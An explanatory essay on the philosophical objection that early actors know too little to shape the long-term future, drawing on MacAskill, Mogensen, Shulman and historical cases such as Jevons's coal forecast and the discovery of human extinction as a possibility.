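# The objection that early actors know too little to shape the long-term future

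## What is the objection, and what is it an objection to?

Longtermism is the view that how good our actions are depends largely on their effects on the very long-run future. One objection to acting on this view is that people early in a civilisation's history know too little to do it well. They may have unusual power over what comes later, but they are also the least able to tell which dangers and remedies matter, and their values may be cruder than their successors'.

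Longtermism comes in several strengths. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the stronger view that far-future effects are the most important determinant of both how good our options are and what we ought to do. They state the claims about value and duty as separate theses because a person might accept the first and still think that duty depends on other things.

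The view gets much of its force from the number of people who may live in the future. In a newspaper essay, MacAskill supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and that world population falls to a tenth of its present size. Even then, 99.5 percent of all human experience would still lie ahead. An early actor is a person or group that acts before most of the people who will ever live have been born, and on these assumptions everyone alive today is an early actor.

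### The hinge of history

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought our position was more special than that. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history". He based this on the speed of recent scientific and technological change and the powers it would soon give us over our surroundings, ourselves and our successors. He thought that if we act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020) collects these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it.

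The wiki entry *hinge of history* lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky among those who have endorsed Parfit's view. The entry was written for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with given resources.

MacAskill tests a sharpened version, on which we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this is a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's wording assumes a vast future population, and preventing extinction would not be urgent if we knew that humanity would survive. The objection from ignorance doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it assumes only that early people may have more power over the future than later ones.

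### Why early people might have more power

Leverage here means how much a unit of resources can change the long-term future, for better or worse, regardless of whether the actor knows how to use it. There are a few basic reasons to expect early people to have a lot of it.

One reason early actors might have unusual influence is that few people share control. MacAskill observes that a civilisation on a single planet is tiny compared with an interstellar one, so any given sum is a larger fraction of its total wealth. A message today can also reach almost anyone almost at once, while the nearest other star system is four light-years away. But being small increases each person's influence only if later generations are larger. A commenter on MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the forum post that began the exchange, noted that if every generation were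 a tenth of its size, each person would control a larger share of a smaller future, and the two effects would roughly cancel.

Institutions and values may also be easier to shape while they are young. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. Crooked Timber's critical review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), lists this pattern, which MacAskill calls "early plasticity, later rigidity", among the book's contentious claims. Some founders have believed this about the institutions they were creating. John Adams, later the second US president, expected American institutions to last for thousands of years and thought that if they began wrong, only an accident would put them right.

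In *The Abolition of Man*, which MacAskill's post quotes at length, C. S. Lewis argued that each generation has power over its successors but also rebels against its predecessors, which limits their power. Being early does not guarantee leverage if later people can undo what earlier people did. Lewis thought the real master would be whichever age first learned to make its descendants what it pleased, and he imagined that age as far in the future.

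The remaining reason is that no event has yet settled the outcome. Ord, replying to MacAskill's post, stressed that some events can happen only once. Two examples are extinction and value lock-in, after which a single set of values controls the future indefinitely. The researcher Carl Shulman added an annual probability to this argument. Suppose that each year carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event. The chance that the future is still open is then about 37 percent after a thousand years and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand, so most people who live late would find the outcome already settled.

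The fact that causes come before their effects adds little to the case for early leverage. MacAskill calculates that the first person who ever lives has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person, so that case has to rest on the other considerations.

### The argument from ignorance

Those considerations don't imply that early people would use their leverage well. The objection starts from this point, and its strongest form is as follows.

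1. The good that an actor can expect to do for the long-term future depends on leverage and on how well the actor judges what to do with it.
2. Early actors know less than their successors will about which dangers threaten the future and which interventions would reduce them.
3. Early actors hold cruder values and moral theories than their successors will, and so are more likely to aim at the wrong outcome.
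4. Early actors have alternatives to acting on their own judgement: they can pass resources on, leave a decision open, or do nothing.
5. Therefore early actors should discount the value of long-term action now, defer to their successors, or refrain.

Premises 2 and 3 describe what we can call epistemic immaturity, which means knowing less than one's successors about the facts, methods and values that bear on a decision. Someone could accept the premise about facts but reject the one about values. MacAskill's post divides growing knowledge into science and technology, social science (including the ability to forecast the effects of our actions), and values. He thinks we are clearly improving at the first two, but he calls it more contentious whether values improve, because the answer depends on one's view of moral truth.

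MacAskill gives examples of both factual and moral ignorance. He says we do not yet know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, whether civilisation would recover from a smaller one, or how to forecast more than a few years ahead. He also says that philosophers have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny probability of enormous value, and little understanding of how to decide when unsure which moral view is right.

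Better factual knowledge can also make an actor with bad values more effective at pursuing them. Riley Harris's *Summary*, a digest of MacAskill's chapter, makes this point about an educated European of 1600, who might have used modern science to pursue a worse moral view. So progress on facts alone would not answer the objection.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The conclusion in step 5 has an "or" in it, and critics of longtermism can mean quite different things by it.

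- The weak version is that early action is worth less than its leverage suggests. A donor halves her estimate of a project's value because she may have misunderstood the danger it addresses.
- The comparative version is that early actors should pass resources to their successors. The donor puts the money in a fund for trustees to spend a century from now.
- The strong version is that early actors should avoid long-term action because it may do harm. A founder declines to write an unamendable constitution, for fear that its values are wrong.

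A little arithmetic separates them. Suppose that a decision adds an amount L to the value of the future if the actor gets it right and subtracts L if she gets it wrong. If she is right with probability p, her expected contribution is

pL − (1 − p)L = (2p − 1)L.

With p at 0.6, this comes to 0.2L, well short of the L the early actor would expect from her leverage alone, so the weak version is true. If a successor has half the leverage but a p of 0.8, the successor's figure is 0.6 × 0.5L, or 0.3L, and the early actor should hand over her resources, provided that enough of them reach the successor. If the early actor's p is instead 0.4, she can expect to do harm, and more of it the more leverage she has.

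The strong version therefore requires more than ignorance. An actor who knows nothing is right half the time and has an expected contribution of zero. For that contribution to be negative, she must be systematically misled, or her mistakes must do more harm than her successes do good.

MacAskill's own example supports only the comparative version. He imagines that you have a 60 percent chance of using a resource well and a future person has an 80 percent chance, with a good use worth 1 and a bad use worth 0. You should then pass the resource on, even at a loss of up to 0.2. Because a bad use is worth 0 and not a negative amount, ignorance in this example never makes action worse than inaction. Elsewhere in the chapter, though, he says that if we are morally mistaken enough, even our best-intended efforts today might be harmful.

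Critics tend to use political ideologies as historical examples of harm. An essay in Common Dreams (2021) points out that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis appealed to a "Thousand-Year Reich" in the same way. The essay does not suggest that people who now believe in the hinge of history would accept atrocities. These cases were picked because they are frightening, so they are weak evidence of how long-term projects usually turn out. They also involve people with terrible values and great confidence, which makes them far more relevant to premise 3 than to premise 2.

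A milder version of the objection rules out only irreversible acts. The review *What We Owe the Future, William MacAskill* argues that because future people will probably have more insight than we do, we should keep their options open and avoid locking in our own judgements. The reviewer admits, though, that openness is itself a value, and one that later generations may regret.

### Pivotal times and influential times

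The comparative version depends on the distinction between direct work and investment. Direct work means spending money or labour now to change an outcome, while investment means saving money or building a group of like-minded people in order to do more later. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if spent on direct work at that time.

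Unlike leverage, influentialness includes what the actor knows. MacAskill gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but is in no position to know it. Her time is pivotal, because a great deal depends on what she does, but it is not influential, because she has no way of turning resources into large amounts of expected good. In the comments on his 2019 post, MacAskill adds that influentialness is zero where knowledge is zero, however small the population. Leverage and knowledge therefore multiply, so if either is zero, more of the other does not help.

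An advocate of early action therefore needs evidence that we live at a pivotal time and that we know enough to make use of it. Anyone who calls our time highly influential, in MacAskill's sense, is already claiming that we have that knowledge. Influence in this sense can also differ between people alive at the same time. A rural farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the present important, so MacAskill suggests assessing people at particular times rather than times alone.

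Mogensen points out that if influentialness is the good that a person *can* do, it is unclear why ignorance should reduce it. The hunter-gatherer could perform the history-shaping act but has no reason to pick it. Bad moral beliefs likewise leave the best option available and only make people less likely to choose it. Mogensen proposes that we suppose the person tries to do the most good through direct work, choosing by her own factual and moral beliefs, and then value her choice by our beliefs. On this reading, ignorance and bad moral beliefs, the two strands of the objection, both lower influentialness, as MacAskill intends.

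Mogensen is less hopeful that direct work can be clearly distinguished from investment. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, yet he treats shaping a society's lasting values, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible opportunity for direct work. Both change minds now for a distant benefit. Calling anything done for the far future an investment would not help, because longtermists would then favour investment by definition. The advice to "leave it to your successors" is therefore clear for money in a fund but much less so for schools, laws or research.

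### Patience and urgency

Longtermists disagree about whether the crucial time for them to act is mainly now, as urgent longtermists think, or mainly in the future, as patient longtermists think. According to *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, patient longtermists favour research into priorities, building a lasting movement, saving money for later longtermists to use, and acquiring skills that serve those ends. Part of the patient view's appeal is compound growth. MacAskill notes that a fund earning a real return of 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. The comparative version of the objection is another reason for patience, because the people who inherit the fund should know better what to do with it.

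A patient longtermist can invest by paying to train researchers as well as by saving money, and an urgent longtermist who expects a crisis in thirty years may sensibly save until then. 80,000 Hours reports that most people in the debate give some credence to both the patient and urgent views. MacAskill himself recommended a mixture in 2019.

MacAskill has since moved towards urgency. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence within three to five years. He also said that reasoning from the details of particular trends had predicted events better than his earlier presumption that our time is ordinary, though he admitted he had checked this only informally. A good forecasting record is some evidence against premise 2, at least over short horizons. It is not evidence against premise 3, and in the same interview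 MacAskill said he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like.

Those who favour early action have three main replies to the objection. First, early actors' greater leverage can outweigh their ignorance, because a clumsy attempt to shape the future while it is easy to change may do more good than a skilful attempt later. Second, early actors can do research to reduce their ignorance, so they do not have to either guess or leave the work to others. Third, waiting loses opportunities to do good, some of which no later generation can recover, however wise it is.

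## Does the growth of knowledge since 1600 show that later people are better placed?

The objection assumes that early actors know less than their successors will, and the main evidence for this comes from the past. MacAskill asks what we would want a well-meaning person in 1600 to have done with money meant for the long-term future. He would prefer that she had passed it on to us, and he thinks we should expect later people to be better placed than us in the same way. In his chapter on the hinge of history, he turns this into an inductive argument, roughly as follows.

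1. The influentialness of comparable people has been rising over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will probably go on growing.
3. So the future people to whom we can pass resources will probably be more influential than we are.

This argument is separate from MacAskill's claim that any one person is very unlikely to be among the most influential people who will ever live. An earlier version of the argument appears in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, where he reasons that a steady fall in influentialness would have been a good reason to act now, while a steady rise suggests that the most influential times are still to come. The case for waiting is stronger if we also understand why influentialness has been rising and expect the cause to persist. MacAskill thinks the cause is mostly growing knowledge, and his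 definition of influentialness already includes knowledge.

### What people at earlier dates could not have known

The comparison with 1600 is the easiest to accept. MacAskill notes that a well-educated European of the time believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw generated mice, and that a murdered body would bleed in the presence of the murderer. Asteroids and supervolcanoes already threatened humanity, but nobody knew about these dangers or could have done anything about them. He gives even more weight to the moral beliefs of the period, most of which we would now reject.

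She also lacked concepts that people now use to think about the far future. The 2019 post mentions expected utility theory, which ranks options by the value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability, and population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. She had no idea how long humanity might last either. MacAskill concludes that she would have had no clue how to improve the long-run future and might well have done harm. He says much the same of someone in 1900, who would have had some of these concepts, and even of someone in 1990, before people became aware of the risks from artificial intelligence.

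In the later chapter, MacAskill replaces 1900 and 1990 with 1920 and 1970, and admits that the argument is less clear-cut for these dates. An altruist in 1970 had not heard of nuclear winter, which scientists developed as an idea only in the 1980s. The scientific consensus on man-made climate change was just starting to form. Population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984, and MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone without it would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes. Nobody could have known how successful deep learning (training large neural networks on data) would be, so nobody knew what technical AI safety work should look like.

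Shulman disputed the claim about 1990 in a comment on the 2019 post. He pointed out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed human-level AI and global disaster since the field began, and that forward-looking people had worried about engineered plagues since the early twentieth century. He thought a movement that set out to list the ways humanity might die out would have found both dangers and could have started work on them. MacAskill replied that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", but he still doubted that he would have picked out AI if he had been alive in the 1950s. He mentioned the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists who focused on nanotechnology in the late 1980s, as a possible parallel.

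This exchange leaves the recent comparisons much weaker than the one with 1600. Nobody in 1600 could have found the dangers by looking for them, whereas someone in 1970 could have found several but would have struggled to rank them and to think of something useful to do.

As a check, MacAskill asks how well people at each date could help their own contemporaries. He thinks this ability has risen, even though the world is now richer and has already solved many of its easier problems. In the 1920s no one had the technology to provide cheap life-saving medicines to the poorest people, and since the 1970s researchers have learned much more about public health and which aid programmes work. He grants that eradicating smallpox was enormously cost-effective, but doubts that a donor could have identified it in advance, given how often aid spending had failed.

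Shulman used the same example to argue the opposite. Smallpox eradication produced far higher returns than the global health projects donors fund today, because today's donors work in a more crowded field. The campaign's organisers also chose it without hindsight. So the case supports MacAskill if we ask what a typical donor of the time would have funded, and Shulman if we ask what a well-informed donor could have funded.

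### Three kinds of knowledge, and what is still missing

The 2019 post distinguishes knowledge of technology, social science and values, and MacAskill is least sure of progress in values. Of the other two, technology supports the forecast better. It has an obvious record of improvement that we can check by using it, and a donor with better technology can do more good with the same money. There is much less evidence of progress in long-range prediction. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that the science of good forecasting was in its infancy and that the study of reliable long-term forecasting was almost nonexistent. We can therefore be more confident that later people will have better medicines and telescopes than that they will foresee the effects of a law three centuries ahead. Such foresight matters more to someone trying to shape the long-term future.

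MacAskill expects further progress partly because of specific gaps in what we know. These include whether civilisation would recover from a disaster, how synthetic biology and AI will develop, how to handle the possibility of creating infinite value, and how good we should expect the continuation of human civilisation to be.

Filling some of these gaps could reverse a decision. If civilisation would almost always recover from a collapse, a donor trying to improve the long-term future should care much less about disasters that leave survivors. If she learned that humanity's future would probably be bad, she might stop trying to prolong it. The 2019 post calls such discoveries crucial considerations. MacAskill argues that because people found several in the past few decades, we should confidently expect to find more.

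An early actor can have good reason to pass resources on without being sure that her successors will find something better. MacAskill imagines that your best option is worth 1, and that a future person has a 50 percent chance of having an option worth 2 and a 50 percent chance of having only one worth 0.5. The expected value of passing the resources on is 1.25, so you should do so. If the chance of the better option is only 10 percent, the expected value falls to 0.65, and you should spend the resources yourself. To tell these cases apart, we need some idea of how likely it is that anyone will answer the open questions and how much better the resulting options would be, as well as a list of the questions.

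MacAskill thinks future people will plausibly be far smarter and better informed than the most brilliant people today, helped by better education and nutrition, more powerful computers and AI, and perhaps technologies that enhance the mind. They will also have more research to draw on about how to use resources well.

### Whose beliefs measure the influence of the past?

Mogensen doubts that ignorance lowers influentialness, partly because of how MacAskill defines the term. MacAskill's definition refers to expected good, and he says explicitly that the probabilities used to calculate it are our own. The argument that ignorance lowers influentialness seems to need the probabilities of the people of the time instead, because ours include hindsight about which of their acts would matter.

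Suppose a donor in 1600 wants to do as much good as possible and can fund either masses for the dead or a college of natural philosophers. She believes the masses are worth 10 units of good and the college 1, while we believe the masses are worth 0 and the college 8.

- If we use her beliefs throughout, the most good she can do is 10.
- If we use our beliefs throughout, the most good she can do is 8.
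- If we let her choose by her beliefs and then value her choice by ours, she does no good at all.

She looks highly influential if we use her beliefs throughout, because she is both wrong and confident. She also looks influential if we use ours, because the college was available whether or not she could see its value. Bad moral beliefs don't remove the option either, which is awkward for MacAskill, who calls moral progress the most important reason influentialness has risen.

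The last line of the example applies Mogensen's repair, which gives MacAskill the result he wants for 1600. Because influentialness covers only direct work, we have to suppose that she was trying to do the most good by direct work in particular. Mogensen finds this a rather unnatural goal to attribute to anyone, but doesn't think it ruins the repair.

The repaired measure still depends on what else we change when we give the donor her new aim, a problem Shulman raised in the comments on the 2019 post. No longtermist movement existed in earlier centuries, so the actual returns to all its strategies were zero. To estimate what they would have been, we have to put some modern ideas into the past. If we give the donor of 1600 only a wish to do good, she pays for the masses, but she may well fund the college if we also give her the habit of asking what will matter in several centuries.

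Shulman thought that a longtermist in 1600 should mostly have built a movement, but should also have helped institutions such as science and the Enlightenment to grow. MacAskill doubted that anyone then could have known that this was a good way to influence the long-run future. Shulman answered that only a narrow circle holds longtermist views today, just as only a narrow circle in 1600 believed in Baconian science, the programme of systematic experiment named after Francis Bacon. In his view, the fair comparison is between unusual reformers then and now. Today's reformers still know more facts, but their advantage is smaller than it would be over a typical educated European who believed in werewolves.

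### Did past people only invest?

The donor's college also illustrates a problem with the distinction between direct work and investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment. Mogensen asks whether spending money to increase their number also counts, and whether spending time to increase their influence instead does. Treating these cases differently would be odd. Persuading a society to abolish judicial torture, however, could count as direct work, because it would change values lastingly without necessarily creating any impartial altruists. Mogensen sees no strict contradiction in drawing the line there, but he wonders why anyone would want to draw it that way.

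Where we draw the line between direct work and investment affects the trend itself. Past people had a hand in everything we can do, so it seems strange to call them less influential than we are. Mogensen's explanation is that they achieved much of this through the opportunities, abilities and goals of later people, and MacAskill's definition lets us count all of that as a return on investment. If a donor funds a college in 1600 that trains the people who train the scientists who discover vaccines, the donor gets little or no credit for direct work, while the scientists get a great deal. Part of the rise in influentialness since 1600 may therefore come from crediting later people with the results of earlier people's work.

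A commenter on the 2019 post saw the same difficulty in present-day work. Preventing extinction is supposed to be a leading example of direct work, but he called it "the mother of all punting strategies" because it also leaves every other decision to later generations. Another reader answered that preventing extinction benefits all future generations directly, whereas an investment helps mainly through the people who live at the most influential times. The distinction is usable, though the reader admitted that it was an open question whether any project counts as investment in that strict sense.

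### When both returns rise together

Suppose that we could draw the line cleanly, and that direct work has become more valuable over time. Mogensen argues that this still wouldn't show that we should wait. A donor needs to know whether direct work or investment does more good *now*, and MacAskill's trend covers only direct work. People in 1600 were probably bad at investing for the long term as well. If the expected good from investment has risen with the expected good from direct work and always equalled it, then history supports predicting that the two are equal today.

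A rise in the value of direct work is a reason to invest only if enough of the money reaches the later people who can use it better. Suppose that a unit of money spent on direct work does 1 unit of good this century, 2 in the next and 4 in the one after, but that half of whatever people save disappears each century through theft, war, bad management or a change of purpose. A donor who spends a unit now does 1 unit of good. A donor who saves it for a century leaves half a unit, which also does 1 unit of good. A donor facing the same choice a century later would do 2 units of good either way. Direct work becomes steadily more valuable in this example, but no donor has a reason to wait.

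In this example the savings earn no interest. With interest, the losses would have to be larger to cancel the gain, so Mogensen's example of exact equality is a special case. In general, the trend favours waiting only if the growth in what successors can do with a unit, together with the return on savings, outweighs the losses in the meantime.

MacAskill's question about 1600 leaves these losses out. He asks whether we would prefer the money to reach us, which assumes that it would. He also specifies that earlier generations were less influential only in the sense that they could do less good by spending directly. His position is consistent, but a donor who accepts everything he says about the growth of knowledge still needs a separate estimate of how much of her money will reach later people.

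### How far can we extend the trend?

MacAskill's forecast depends on a trend, and it isn't clear that he has one. Across the post and the chapter, he compares five past dates with the present. Mogensen observes that he says little to show that people in the past were more influential than those who lived before them. Suppose that influentialness was 1 in 1600, 6 in 1920 and 3 in 1970, and is 10 today. Today would score higher than every earlier date, but there would be no steady rise to extend. Taken alone, the comparisons show only that the present is more influential than the past, which many believers in the hinge of history would gladly accept.

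Some of the comparisons may also be wrong. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work directly on long-run dangers, because the fields that deal with them hardly existed. He argued that founding a field such as AI safety does more good per person than making it 1 percent larger once it has grown. Another commenter on the 2019 post was unsure whether influence had risen even since 1600, when there were fewer people and less competition to shape opinion. He concluded that if we can't tell which way influence moved in the past, we can't use induction to predict which way it will move next.

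MacAskill's candidates for especially influential times also come at irregular intervals. They include the period when the major world religions formed, the drafting of the US Constitution and the Second World War. He thinks people at almost all of these times knew too little to recognise or use the opportunity. But opportunities that come irregularly can disappear while knowledge is still growing.

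We also judge past people by what we now believe. We can safely say that witches don't summon storms, since later discoveries are very unlikely to overturn that. We have less reason for confidence when we fault an altruist of 1970 for not making AI or synthetic biology her top priority. If MacAskill is right that we are still missing crucial considerations, our own priorities may be badly wrong, and we can't be sure how far hers were from the right ones. The evidence that knowledge has grown is therefore strongest for basic science and weaker for priorities, which a longtermist most needs to get right.

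People write down what they learn, so later people can use it without having to discover it again. This is a better reason than the trend since 1600 to expect our successors to know more than we do, unless a catastrophe destroys the record. How fast their knowledge will grow is less certain. MacAskill expects the improvement in our understanding to slow eventually, and says it may have been slowing for the past fifty years. He is answering the worry that people who always expect to learn more would never act, but his point also weakens any forecast that extends the progress since 1600 at the same rate.

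The mechanism also applies only to knowledge, whereas influentialness depends on both knowledge and leverage. If our successors know twice as much about how to use a resource but have a third of our leverage, they can do only two-thirds as much good with it. Someone could therefore accept all of MacAskill's comparisons about knowledge and still expect influentialness to fall from now on.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who replied to MacAskill's post, argued that the rise could not continue indefinitely. One source of our influence is our ability to reduce the risk of extinction. If this risk is 1 percent this century and doubles every century, it reaches 64 percent by the seventh century, and the chance of surviving all seven is about 18 percent. Another doubling would take the risk above 100 percent. Even a constant risk of 10 percent a century leaves only about a 35 percent chance of lasting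 a thousand years. For humanity to have a very long future, the risk must at some point fall close to zero, and the influence that comes from reducing it must fall too.

Shlegeris agreed that influentialness is plausibly still rising. He expected, for instance, that the year people build the first superintelligent AI would be more influential than the year he was writing. But he argued that the rise can't go on for long, so if the future is vast, this century could well be the crucial one even if this decade isn't. That would favour preparing for particular events a few decades away over saving for an unknown purpose in the distant future.

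His argument doesn't cover influence unrelated to extinction. MacAskill suggests, for example, that the time when people begin to settle other solar systems could be highly influential, because longtermists might be able to buy a large share of the future cheaply from people who care mainly about the present. If that is right, influentialness could fall once the danger of extinction passes and then rise again much later. In the comments on the 2019 post, MacAskill accepted that we can't infer the rest of the curve from a local rise or fall. He added that even a fall wouldn't be enough to justify spending now if influentialness might recover while the savings last.

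MacAskill later came to trust this kind of reasoning less. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that extending a fundamental trend sometimes implies that a broader one will break. Early in 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that life was about to change dramatically. AI now gives him a similar reason to doubt that the future will follow the broad pattern of the past. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

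This possibility makes later people likely to know more much sooner, so it doesn't refute the claim that they will know more. But some of the decisions may be made before money saved for the next century can be spent, and the people who know more might be today's actors ten years from now. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that in many cases, though not all, we could leave the new problems until we have superintelligent AI that shares our aims, and let it work out what to do.

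### What the argument supports

The growth of knowledge gives the weak version of the objection solid support. People who tried to shape the far future in 1600 would have had little idea what to aim at, and we have specific reasons to think we are missing important facts too. An early actor should therefore value a long-term project at less than her leverage alone would suggest. None of Mogensen's points count against this, since on his repair, ignorance also lowers a project's value.

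The comparative version of the objection holds only under certain conditions. A donor has reason to pass resources on when her successors will probably know much more about the particular problem, when most of the resources will reach them, and when they will still have something useful to do. For a donor in 1600, the knowledge condition clearly holds, but it is doubtful that any of her money would have reached us. A donor today who wants to reduce a danger she expects within thirty years could save for ten years and learn a good deal, but if she saved for two hundred, the money would be spent too late to help.

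This history gives the strong version of the objection very little support. The donor who pays for masses wastes her money, but in our view she doesn't make the future worse. MacAskill plausibly remarks that someone in 1600 might well have done harm, but he describes no case in which ignorance of the facts would have been enough to cause it. The beliefs of that period that seem most dangerous to us are moral ones, such as the belief that slavery and the torture of heretics were acceptable.

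## How well did earlier people judge long-term dangers?

We can't infer from the growth of knowledge how badly ignorance hurt the people who tried to act early. Some of them may have seen a danger clearly but failed because of rivalry, distrust or self-interest. Only failures caused by misjudgement support the objection.

### Could someone in the 1950s have found the right dangers?

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman disputed MacAskill's claim that even in 1990 a longtermist could not have known about the risks from AI. He named Turing, von Neumann, the statistician I. J. Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky among the pioneers who had discussed human-level AI and global disaster. He added that many of the scientists who feared nuclear weapons also feared germ warfare, and that both AI and engineered plagues had appeared in prominent works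 of fiction.

Some people recognized possible long-term dangers early. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good later argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* notes that he thought such a machine would transform society in ways nobody could imagine. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) gives a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. The timeline stops at 1993 and leaves out works that discussed only whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. People feared germ warfare even earlier, and in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use bacteriological weapons in war.

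The pioneers were much worse at predicting dates. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old AI forecasts, quotes a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In the same period, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. A movement that trusted Good's guess might have used up its money and credibility before the danger was close.

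Almost nobody acted on the warnings. Even the early AI researchers who expected success within a couple of decades showed little interest in safety. Shulman thought that a longtermist movement, if one had existed, could have developed much of the theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), strengthened arms control for biological weapons, and improved the oversight of research with both peaceful and military uses. His point about arms control is easy to believe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no system of inspections, even though its negotiators knew that germ weapons were dangerous, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

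Even after conceding the point, MacAskill doubted that he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. Another commenter guessed that a longtermist movement then would have spread its attention more evenly than today's does. The commenter thought it would have worked more on nuclear weapons, studied nuclear winter and radioactive "dirty" bombs earlier, responded faster to the discovery of asteroid risk, and worried about totalitarian governments that might last forever.

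That would have been a reasonable programme. Suppose the movement had a hundred researchers and a list of five dangers, had no idea how to rank them, and put twenty people on each. If only two of the dangers turned out to matter, forty people would have worked on the right problems. The weak version of the objection is right that this is much worse than a hundred, but it is far better than none.

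### Why nobody drew up the list earlier

A movement must believe that humanity could die out before it can list the ways that might happen. Thomas Moynihan, an intellectual historian who has written a book on how people discovered the possibility of human extinction, argues that for most of Western history even the ablest thinkers did not believe this. He attributes this to background assumptions that made extinction seem impossible, temporary or harmless, not to lower intelligence.

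The most important of these assumptions was the principle of plenitude, which holds that whatever can happen will happen at some time. On Moynihan's reconstruction, Aristotle reasoned that if species could vanish for good, they would already have done so in the endless past. The world is still full of species, so he concluded that they cannot. Stronger forms of the principle held that whatever can happen will happen again and again. This implied that if humanity disappeared, it would eventually return, since its existence had already shown that it was possible.

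The Roman poet Lucretius shows how strong this assumption was. He wrote that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, but also that no kind of creature ever has a last member and that other worlds contain other peoples.

Christian writers often added that the universe is always as full of valuable things as it can be. Around 1800, the theologian William Paley defended mosquitoes and mice by arguing that they fill the places where there are no people and so keep the amount of value in the world above a certain level. Belief in the apocalypse did not make people worry about extinction either. In the Christian version, God separates good souls from bad and completes the moral order, so the end of the world is not a loss to prevent.

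These beliefs gave way slowly. Geologists found that the Earth had existed long before intelligent life appeared on it, which suggested that intelligence was recent and had not already achieved everything it could. Astronomers wondered whether the gap between Mars and Jupiter held the remains of a ruined planet. This possibility disturbed the philosopher William Godwin, who believed that God left no region of matter unpopulated. His daughter, Mary Shelley, wrote *The Last Man*, which Moynihan considers the first novel about human extinction in the modern sense. Until late in the nineteenth century, many people still believed that other planets were inhabited, and that human extinction would therefore not end all intelligent life.

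Moynihan's account is the best historical support for the claim that early people can be too ignorant to act well. If a rich philanthropist in 1700 had paid scholars to study the future for decades, they would not have known which question to ask, and would probably have reported that God or nature would look after the species. By the 1950s, educated people understood that humanity could destroy itself, so this particular obstacle was gone. But we can't rule out that we are missing an equally important question because of some assumption of our own.

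Moynihan's evidence comes mainly from the surviving writings of educated Westerners, and he says that both the record and his reading of it are incomplete. When asked what would undermine his account, he said a text from about 300 BC that discussed humanity's future with as much insight and detail as Ord's work. He admitted that this test was generous to his theory. A few writers could have worried about extinction without writing anything that insightful or detailed, and most people who had such thoughts wouldn't have written them down.

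### Coal and nanotechnology

People who took long-term dangers seriously could still focus on the wrong one. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's industrial lead depended on cheap coal and so couldn't last. Britain used about 84 million tons in 1861, and consumption was growing by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, the country would need some 2,600 million tons in 1961 alone. It would burn more than 100,000 million tons in 110 years, which was more than geologists then thought it could mine.

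Jevons's arithmetic was sound, and he was right that the growth couldn't go on. But British coal output peaked just before the First World War at less than 300 million tons a year, and oil and gas later replaced coal for many uses. Jevons had considered petroleum but dismissed it because he thought its supply was more limited than coal's. He made the mistake the objection warns about, because he knew the trend very well but couldn't foresee the technology that would make it irrelevant.

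The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, took up Jevons's warning in 1866. He argued that Britain should pay off its national debt while it still had the coal to make it rich. This advice was much better than the forecast behind it, because a smaller debt would have helped later generations whether or not they ran out of coal. It is also close to the policy that follows from the comparative version of the objection, which is to leave resources to people who will know how to use them.

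Rationing coal would have been a much riskier response. It would have slowed industry to save fuel, much of which later Britons chose to leave in the ground. It would also have reduced Britain's carbon dioxide emissions, a long-term danger that neither man was trying to prevent. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether rationing would have done more harm than good.

MacAskill's more recent example is the Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler helped to found in 1986. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny machines that could build objects atom by atom. He feared that machines able to copy themselves might escape control and destroy life on Earth. Forty years later, nobody has built such machines, and AI has become the main worry of many people who care about the long-term future.

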